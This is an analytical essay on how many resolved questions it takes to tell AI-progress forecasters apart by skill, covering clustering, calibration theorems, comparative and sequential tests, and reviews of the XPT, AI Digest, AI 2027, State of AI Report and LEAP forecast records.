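Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same *n* questions. Subtracting A's Brier score from B's on each question gives a difference that is positive when A did better. Some questions are much harder than others, and the subtraction removes most of that variation. Let *d* be A's true average advantage and *s* the standard deviation of the differences. If the questions are independent, the average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, which is how far luck typically moves it from *d*.

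A test at the 5% level declares a winner only if the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When A and B are equally good, luck produces a "winner" 5% of the time. When A really is better, we also want a good chance of noticing. For an 80% chance (80% *power*), her true advantage must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity lands above that point 80% of the time. So:

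*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/√*n*

*n* = 2.8² × (*s*/*d*)² = 7.84 (*s*/*d*)²

With *s* = 0.2, an advantage of 0.05 takes about 125 questions to detect, and an advantage of 0.02 takes 784. The first figure is close to what tournament organisers use. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends at least 100 questions to identify top forecasters, and *The forecasting proficiency test* gives roughly the same number.

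By the same formula, A would need an advantage of about 0.28 with only four short-term questions, as in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. That is more than the 0.25 gap between a perfect forecaster and someone who says 50% to everything. With 50 questions and a true advantage of 0.05, the test would detect the advantage only 42% of the time. A's observed advantage would have to be at least 0.055 to be significant, so any significant result in her favor would overstate her true advantage.

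In practice *s* and *d* both depend on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose A always gives the true probability *q* and B is always off by *g*. A's average advantage is then *g*², the standard deviation is 2*g*√(*q*(1 − *q*)), and the formula becomes:

*n* = 31.4 × *q*(1 − *q*) / *g*²

Suppose the true chance is 80% on every question and forecaster A always says 80%. If forecaster B always says 60%, A needs about 125 resolved questions to show that she is more accurate. If B always says 70%, she needs about 500.

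Even smaller gaps between forecasters can take thousands of questions to detect. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) compared the statistics site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 major-league baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds were better on average, but this took about 10,000 games to become clear. For the first game of the 2019 World Series, the two sources gave Washington a 37.9% and a 34.9% chance. If one source's probabilities were always correct and the other's were always three percentage points off, the formula would call for about 7,900 games. People forecasting AI are unlikely ever to have that many independent questions, so their track records can separate them only when they disagree by a lot.

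### Why 200 questions can be worth five

The calculation so far assumes that the questions are independent, but AI questions rarely are. Suppose 200 questions ask whether AI will pass various benchmark thresholds by December, and A is more optimistic than B on all of them. In October a developer releases a model trained with a better method, and it passes most of the thresholds. A wins nearly every question because of this one release, and B would have won nearly all of them if it had come three months later.

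Statisticians handle this by replacing *n* with an effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. If the questions fall into clusters of *m*, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of *r*, the formula is:

Effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The divisor is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the average, since each question shares some of its luck with *m* − 1 others. The table below applies the formula to 200 questions with *r* = 0.2. The last column assumes *s* = 0.2 and gives the advantage that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

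| Clusters | Questions in each | Effective sample size | Detectable advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 5 | 111 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 20 | 42 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 0.25 |

Asking more questions about the same events adds little information. The effective sample size of a single cluster can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here, so ten clusters give at most 50. An organiser using clusters of 20 questions would need 30 clusters, or 600 questions, to reach an effective sample size of 125.

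AI questions are likely to form large clusters. Developers use similar hardware and training methods, and they copy one another's discoveries. Questions with the same deadline all depend on how fast the field moved before that date. Many questions also rely on METR's measurements, so a change to METR's tasks could change the answers to a whole set of questions at once.

Nobody can estimate *r* from a single cluster, because that requires seeing how much clusters differ from one another. If someone makes 200 predictions about one year of AI progress, the record is equivalent to 18 independent questions if *r* is 0.05 and only 2 if *r* is 0.5, and we can't tell from the record which value is closer.

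Correlated outcomes make it harder to separate skill from luck, but the problem is smaller if each forecaster gives higher probabilities than the other on some questions and lower on others. If forecaster A is higher than B on two questions, a surprise that makes both events happen helps her twice. If she is higher on one and lower on the other, the same surprise helps her once and hurts her once, so much of the luck cancels. People with short timelines tend to give higher probabilities than their rivals on almost everything, so questions on which they give lower ones would be especially useful.

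Karger and colleagues suggest choosing early-warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other. The first requirement limits how far one can meet the second. If two signs each have a correlation of 0.7 with the arrival of transformative AI and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An organiser who chooses more relevant questions should therefore expect to find fewer independent ones.

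### Passing a test without knowing anything

So far the test has compared two people, but forecasters often present a record alone, usually as a chart showing good calibration. Such a chart is easy to produce. A forecaster could give 70% to each of ten events, seven almost certain to happen and three almost certain not to, and be perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would be 0.21, though, while someone who used what they knew to give probabilities near 100% or 0% would score close to zero.

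That trick requires choosing the questions, but a forecaster can also become calibrated without choosing them or having any skill. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can give a probability of rain every day and end up calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days, as long as she may choose her forecasts partly at random.

In their survey *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra give a proof that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather and wants to ruin her calibration. If she doesn't randomise, he can make it rain whenever she gives a chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry whenever she gives 50% or more, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points.

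Now suppose he must announce his strategy first, including the odds he uses if he randomises. Each morning she works out the chance of rain that his strategy implies and rounds it to the nearest 1%. Over many days her forecasts will match the frequencies of rain, apart from the rounding. She needs no knowledge of weather because he has told her the odds.

The last step uses the minimax theorem from game theory, which applies to games with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player could guarantee a certain average result after hearing the opponent's strategy, some randomised strategy guarantees the same result without hearing it. So some randomised way of forecasting keeps the forecaster calibrated whatever her opponent does. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so it can't hurt her calibration more than the opponent could.

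Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this far beyond calibration. The extension covers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a finite list of forecasts and outcomes. If someone who states the true probabilities will pass with, say, 95% probability, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows only the test can also pass with 95% probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

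The same argument applies when the forecaster's goal is to pass a test. If the opponent announces his strategy first, she can state the probabilities it implies, which are the true ones, so she passes. A more general minimax theorem then gives her a randomised method that works without the announcement. Foster and Vohra add that keeping the test secret doesn't stop her, because she can treat it as a random draw from tests she knows. The economist Eran Shmaya later proved a similar result for every "Borel" test, a class that includes essentially any test one could write down, even one that needs an infinite record.

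These theorems concern forecasters who deliberately try to pass a test, which is why Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the field "strategic hypothesis testing." They also prove that a method for passing exists without showing that anyone could carry it out. In the 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, a problem whose difficulty many encryption schemes rely on.

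There is no sign that AI forecasters are doing this. But the theorems show why a single forecaster's calibration is weak evidence of knowledge, however long the record, and why it needs to be supported by a comparison with a baseline.

A tester can get around the theorems by ruling out some possibilities in advance. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) allows only theories that a person could learn from data and that eventually give stable predictions. The expert must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes this test, and an uninformed one can't pass by faking knowledge. In the economist Colin Stewart's approach, the tester starts with prior beliefs about what produces the events and accepts that a true expert may fail in cases those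 beliefs make very unlikely.

Either approach could work for AI if people agreed on which kinds of progress were possible. For example, a tester might assume that benchmark scores follow one of a few smooth trends. But a forecaster who expects AI to start speeding up its own development rejects that assumption, so the tester would be assuming an answer to part of the dispute.

### Comparing rival experts

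A proper score isn't enough to establish a lone forecaster's skill either, because the best achievable log score depends on how predictable the events are, which nobody knows beforehand. A mediocre score might come from a bad forecaster or from events that were close to coin tosses. Two forecasters who answer the same questions face the same unpredictability, so the difference between their scores is still evidence of which one is more skilled.

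Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The tester starts by trusting both equally and updates after every outcome, much as a reader would with likelihood ratios. Suppose A knows that an event has probability *a*, while B says *b*. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio in B's favour is multiplied by *b*/*a*. If it doesn't, it is multiplied by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). The average multiplier is:

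*a* × *b*/*a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) = *b* + (1 − *b*) = 1

B's ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, can't go below zero and doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality implies that such a quantity has at most a 1-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20, so B can seldom look much better than A, however long they continue. Every real disagreement also tends to push his ratio down. An earlier theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine limits how long he can keep disagreeing before the ratio falls close to zero, so the tester can fix the number of questions in advance.

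Suppose again that A forecasts 80% and B forecasts 70%, and that the true chance is 80%. After about 220 independent questions, there is an 80% chance that the evidence favors A by at least 20 to 1. The earlier test needed about 500 questions because it had to rule out a tie, which would happen if the true chance were 75%. This test needs fewer because it assumes that either A or B is exactly right, and 80% is easier to tell apart from 70% than from 75%.

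B can't use the strategy from the previous theorems. A lone forecaster can handle an opponent who picks the weather's behaviour by lottery, because she can calculate and state the average probabilities over the lottery. But if A knows the lottery's result, A's probabilities will be better than those averages, and the test will detect the difference.

The result is more hopeful, but it requires at least one expert to know the true probabilities, and no AI forecaster does. According to Foster and Vohra, Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni showed that when neither expert knows them, both can produce forecasts that pass a comparative test of this kind. Beating a rival shows only that a forecaster is better than that rival, who may be very inaccurate.

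The rival's forecasts also need to stay hidden. If B knows A's method and how the tester will compare the two forecasters, then A is part of a known test, and the earlier theorems apply again. AI forecasters often publish their models, spreadsheets and reasoning, which is good for public debate, but anyone running a contest should collect the forecasts before the participants see one another's.

Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a more detailed comparison, called *cross-calibration*. A tester might look only at questions where forecaster A gave 70% and forecaster B gave 40%. If 70% of those events happen, A passes and B fails, even if both look calibrated on the full set. This test needs many questions. If each forecaster uses ten different probabilities, there are 100 combinations, so 200 questions would average only two per combination.

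### Scoring forecasts before the outcome

Much of the luck in a Brier score comes from whether the event happens. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, look for skill sooner by scoring forecasts against later crowd forecasts. If *c* is the crowd's later probability, a simple version replaces the Brier score (*p* − *o*)² with:

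Score against the crowd = (*p* − *c*)²

Suppose the true chance is 80%, A says 80% and B says 70%. Over the next month, news moves the crowd's forecast to either 90% or 70%, with equal probability. If we score A and B against the crowd's new forecast instead of the outcome, A's average advantage is still 0.01, but the standard deviation of the difference in their scores falls from 0.08 to 0.02. The number of independent questions needed therefore falls from about 500 to about 31.

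This works only if the later crowd is right on average. If it stays at 70% while the true chance is 80%, B gets a perfect score and A loses, and more questions will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Waiting longer helps because a later crowd has seen more of what happened. This improves on reciprocal scoring, in which everyone forecasts at about the same time with much the same information. For transformative AI, though, the crowd may still be guessing for years, and a high score might only show that someone predicted how opinion would change.

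If many people on a platform read *AI 2027* and raise their forecasts, it will also score better against the crowd, even if it is wrong. The questions are still correlated, since a single piece of news can move the crowd's forecasts on all of them. If the 31 score differences have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as two independent questions.

There is some evidence that scores of this general kind identify good forecasters. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) tested five ways of scoring people without using outcomes. Across 14 datasets, the people with the best scores tended to be more accurate when judged against the outcomes. As with reciprocal scoring, nobody can run that check on AGI forecasts yet. Karger and colleagues themselves recommend treating such measures warily, and trusting them only if they reduce noise or bias or help predict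 real outcomes.

### Checking the score as results come in

The usual 5% test also assumes that the tester chooses the number of questions beforehand and checks the result once. People who follow AI forecasts check the scores whenever a question resolves, and they are most likely to write about them when one forecaster is ahead. If a tester checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a false winner rises from 5% to about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

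Testing many people has a similar effect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none beat the market prices they had been given.

Choe and Ramdas solve the problem of repeated checking with a *confidence sequence*, a range for A's average advantage so far that is recalculated after every question. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the test, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at one time chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, a tester can therefore check daily and stop whenever she likes.

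The method uses the same fair-game argument as the comparison of experts. Someone starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the claim that A is no better than B on average. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks the total.

This range is wider than an ordinary interval, which extends about 0.035 on either side of the observed difference with 125 questions and *s* = 0.2. Choe and Ramdas's simplest formula gives about 0.054, assuming it is tuned for 125 questions and extreme differences are no more common than in a normal distribution. A would need about 240 questions instead of 125 to have an 80% chance of an advantage of 0.05 being detected by the last one.

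In return, the method assumes very little. The older Diebold–Mariano test, which economists often use to compare forecasts, requires the pattern of score differences to stay stable over time. Choe and Ramdas's method doesn't, which is useful in a field where progress may suddenly speed up. Its main requirement is that score differences stay within a fixed limit. Brier scores meet this requirement, but log scores don't unless they are capped, and a capped log score is no longer proper. For yes-or-no questions, Choe and Ramdas also offer a rescaled version.

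These sequential methods test which forecaster is better on average. Some others test whether B is at least as good as A on every question. A could disprove that claim by being slightly better than B on Sundays, even if A were much worse on the other six days and therefore worse on average.

For AI forecasts, the biggest difficulty is the order in which questions open and resolve. In the basic version of the method, both forecasters answer a question and see the outcome before answering the next one. Baseball forecasts work this way, but most AI tournaments open many questions together and resolve many of them at the end of the year. Choe and Ramdas treat overlapping forecasts as a separate case. A cruder solution is to average the scores in each batch and count the batch as one observation, provided that one batch resolves before the next opens. With *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2, ten yearly batches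 of 20 questions would give a margin of about ±0.09, so an advantage of 0.05 would probably still look like luck after a decade.

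## How accurate have forecasts of near-term AI progress been?

Some AI forecasts have already resolved, so their accuracy can be checked now. One of the most carefully designed records comes from the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It put 172 questions to 169 participants, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Only some of those 38 were about AI; the others covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

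### Three years ahead

AI progress surprised both groups of participants, the superforecasters more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
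| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the outcomes were independent, and the same few years of progress in language models produced all four. If they count as a single surprise, the typical ratio for one question, about 2.8 to 1, is a fairer figure.

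The domain experts' advantage on AI disappears over the full set of 38 questions, which also covered other subjects. On the full set, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

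The institute found that the typical member of each group did no better than either of two simple baselines, an algorithm that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Predicting no change would have been wrong for every AI outcome in the table, so that algorithm must have done well on other questions.

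Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat a forecast of "no change", but it didn't beat a forecast that extended the existing trend. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This may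 explain the result, since the events of 2025 can't do much to show whether the more or less worried participants are right if both expected similar things by then.

It is also unclear how much the "domain experts" knew about machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in it. He thought the organisers had picked people with respectable publications on one of the tournament's risks, but he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants and may have missed the people who build AI systems. The table shows how well people who study AI's risks forecast its progress, and AI engineers might have done better or worse.

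### One year ahead

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI reports that 421 people answered, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in the AI Digest's newsletter. They were fairly junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the date for a 50% chance of it was 2047. The median respondent therefore represents people who follow AI closely and expect it to move fast.

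The table shows the rise that the median respondent expected divided by the rise that occurred. A forecast with a ratio of 1 was exactly right, and one with a ratio between 0 and 2 was closer to the truth than a forecast of no change.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected rise / actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
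| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

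The respondents' forecasts were much more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. They were also more accurate on revenue, even though respondents expected less than half the actual rise. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than theirs.

Some of the precision is accidental. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled in the combined median of 40%. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 raised the starting score to 71.7%. The median forecast implied a further gain of 16 points from there, and the actual gain was nine.

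An error of a few points on any of these benchmarks could come from the forecast or from the test. OpenAI measured the 24% figure itself, while Epoch AI measured the final result, and Epoch's scores tend to be lower. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

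Respondents' explanations suggest some reasons for the larger errors. On Cybench, many didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores. On revenue, part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

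Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models posed. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be properly resolved because OpenAI dropped that category. These three outcomes are weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill because they all went in the same direction and one company decided them all.

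Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, meaning ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 77% of the 906 valid intervals did contain it, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This is weak evidence of calibration, though, because the intervals cover only seven outcomes. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. If one more outcome had surprised respondents as much as revenue did, they would have looked overconfident.

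Epoch AI compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group's average forecasting score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, where higher is better. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (*p* = 0.39). The difference is also tiny compared with the spread of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. People with short timelines did forecast higher benchmark scores, but the actual results didn't favor either group much. With only five related benchmarks over one year, the comparison couldn't have detected a modest difference in skill.

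A few people with well-known views on timelines did well individually. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413, and three members of the AI Futures Project who forecast under their own names came 10th, 16th and 41st. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were among the shortest of any prominent forecaster, was 41st. The AI Futures Project forecasters gained most on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than the median respondent, and on public concern, where they expected less change. They lost most on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Members could choose whether to reveal their names, so the three published ranks may be better than the group's average.

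The AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and stopped taking entries on 25 January. Final scores won't be available until the year ends.

### When forecasters grade themselves

The scenario *AI 2027* made dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports, as its headline result, that events moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

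That number depends on how the predictions are weighted. The authors sorted 15 of them into categories, and averaging the categories gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The individual average is higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have to average about 53% to produce a mean of 75%.

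The authors prefer the lower figure. They say they are less uncertain about the supply of computing power than about what AI can do with it, so computing power shouldn't dominate the grade. That reason is sensible, and the choice makes their record look worse. But they also use the grade to correct their dates, so the choice of weights affects their forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2028 at 84% or the end of 2029 at 58%, a difference of a year and a half.

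Individual predictions missed in both directions:

- *AI 2027* had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's authors did far better here than the AI Digest's respondents.
- A leading company's valuation was supposed to reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's took until October.

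The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The corrected path is a better test of the model. A track record should still use the published curve, because readers saw that one and because forecasters who are allowed to correct a prediction after seeing the outcome can usually find a correction that improves their score.

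The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Several were easy to get right, such as the description of companies training models to follow a written specification of how to behave. The authors point out that companies were already doing this when *AI 2027* came out. Other predictions were hard to grade. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the authors now estimate zero to two months, but one reader asked how they could grade this without saying which company was ahead. Another reader, who had made his own comparison the previous November, said he would have put the overall pace at 75–80% but called the authors' lower figure fair.

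By August the authors had raised their estimate to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Faster progress in 2026 may explain some of the increase, but the two grades cover different predictions. The authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it would be misleading in a track record, which should include past misses. The update lists other failures, such as the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. The authors consider the prediction about public concern their biggest error, though they wonder whether they should have picked a different measure of it, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

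Each edition of the annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades as hits, partial hits or misses. Of the predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 69 have been graded, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count as half. How partial hits are counted matters more for the 2025 predictions. There were two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate ranges from 20% if partial hits count for nothing to 70% if they count in full.

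None of these predictions came with a probability, so nobody can check their calibration or calculate a Brier score. A success rate of about half could reflect poor judgement about likely events or good judgement about unlikely ones. The State of AI Report says that most of its predictions were about unlikely events, but that is hard to check without probabilities or a baseline. A prediction can also be counted as fully correct on narrow evidence. The report had predicted that a Chinese company would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and it counted a July 2026 lead on one ranking of web-development skill.

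Accuracy varied by topic. With partial hits counted as half, predictions about the AI industry scored 75%, research 63%, hardware 44%, and investment and geopolitics 38% each. The last two categories had only four predictions each, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised either score by 25 percentage points. The authors think their misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which happened, but not within the year.

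Cotra took more care to make her predictions for 2026 scorable. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. If she is calibrated, AI should manage about five of the ten (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). She checked progress in mid-August, with help from two AI models. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, though perhaps not the written paper, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

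That makes between two and four successes with more than four months left, which fits Cotra's forecast of five reasonably well. Her impression is that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted. In January, several people whose views she respects told her she was probably expecting too much.

However, her August check could only have revealed forecasts that underestimated progress, because a prediction that AI will do something by December can come true early but can't fail until December. The same problem affects much of what is known about the largest current panel of AI experts.

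### Judging a forecast before its last date

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a survey that began in June 2025. Its 339 members are experts whom policymakers might plausibly consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff at leading AI companies. They answer new questions every month, usually give a range as well as a median, and explain their reasoning. The experts disagree a great deal, and differences between them account for about half the total variation in their forecasts. The other half comes from each person's own uncertainty.

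Most of LEAP's questions run to 2027, 2030 or 2040, and a few won't have an ordinary right answer even then. One asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics pointed out the difference (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025). A forecast of what share of a panel will choose an answer has to be scored differently from a forecast of how likely an event is.

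Early results mostly show that forecasts were too low. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

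This miss is real, but the test is very small. A reader pointed out that the section had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. With 15 problems, the experts' median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. When they answered, the top four models had solved one each and three between them. On METR's time horizon, where the experts had a longer trend to work from, an AI model nearly reached their year-end median in May.

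LEAP asked its expert panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one by then. The panel's published summary highlights a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the full set of median forecasts from 277 experts, who answered in August and September 2025.

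AI began solving major open problems in mathematics much sooner than forecast. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in the programming language Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

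The experts gave the event a 60% chance, but their forecasts for nearer dates look less accurate. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP and explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The last column is a simple baseline. One problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes were announced, and the baseline assumes that solutions keep arriving at that rate, with or without AI.

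| Deadline | Median expert | Mayland | One solution per 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 80% | 46% |

The median expert gave AI about the same chance of solving a problem by 2027 and by 2030 as mathematicians' historical record would imply. If the proofs themselves count as successes, the experts' Brier scores are 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. These scores together count as one failure, because a single early success settles all three questions.

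But the proofs may not count yet. LEAP's question requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. If there is doubt about how much the AI contributed, five specialists vote on whether its contribution was original, important and probably essential to the solution. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must also appear in a qualifying publication, win general acceptance, and wait at least two years before Clay will consider it. In late November 2026, Clay still listed both problems as "active".

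If LEAP waits for Clay's formal decision, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and the experts' 10% forecast will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Even a decision by 2030 is uncertain. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and Clay announced the prize in 2010. With a similar delay, a decision on the Riemann hypothesis would come in about 2033. But Clay described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled three days after OpenAI's announcement. If LEAP's organisers accept that as a credible report, the 2027 question could resolve as "yes".

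Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because the two-year rule made a formal decision by then almost impossible, so we can infer almost nothing from it about what he expected from AI. His forecasts for both later dates were higher than the experts', and his 40% for 2030 was twice the median. If the formal rules apply, he does slightly better than the experts on 2027, having given the outcome a probability of 0.98 to their 0.90. If the proofs count, the experts beat him by 5 to 1 on that question.

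The experts' written explanations are therefore a better guide to what they got wrong. Some who gave low forecasts cited the two-year rule, and that argument still stands. Others argued that current AI could only apply known techniques, or that the problems would need entirely new kinds of AI system, and the events of 2026 are strong evidence against both claims. Many who gave high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later reported to be Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. He was right about the problem and only a couple of months off on the date, although the solution came from OpenAI. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

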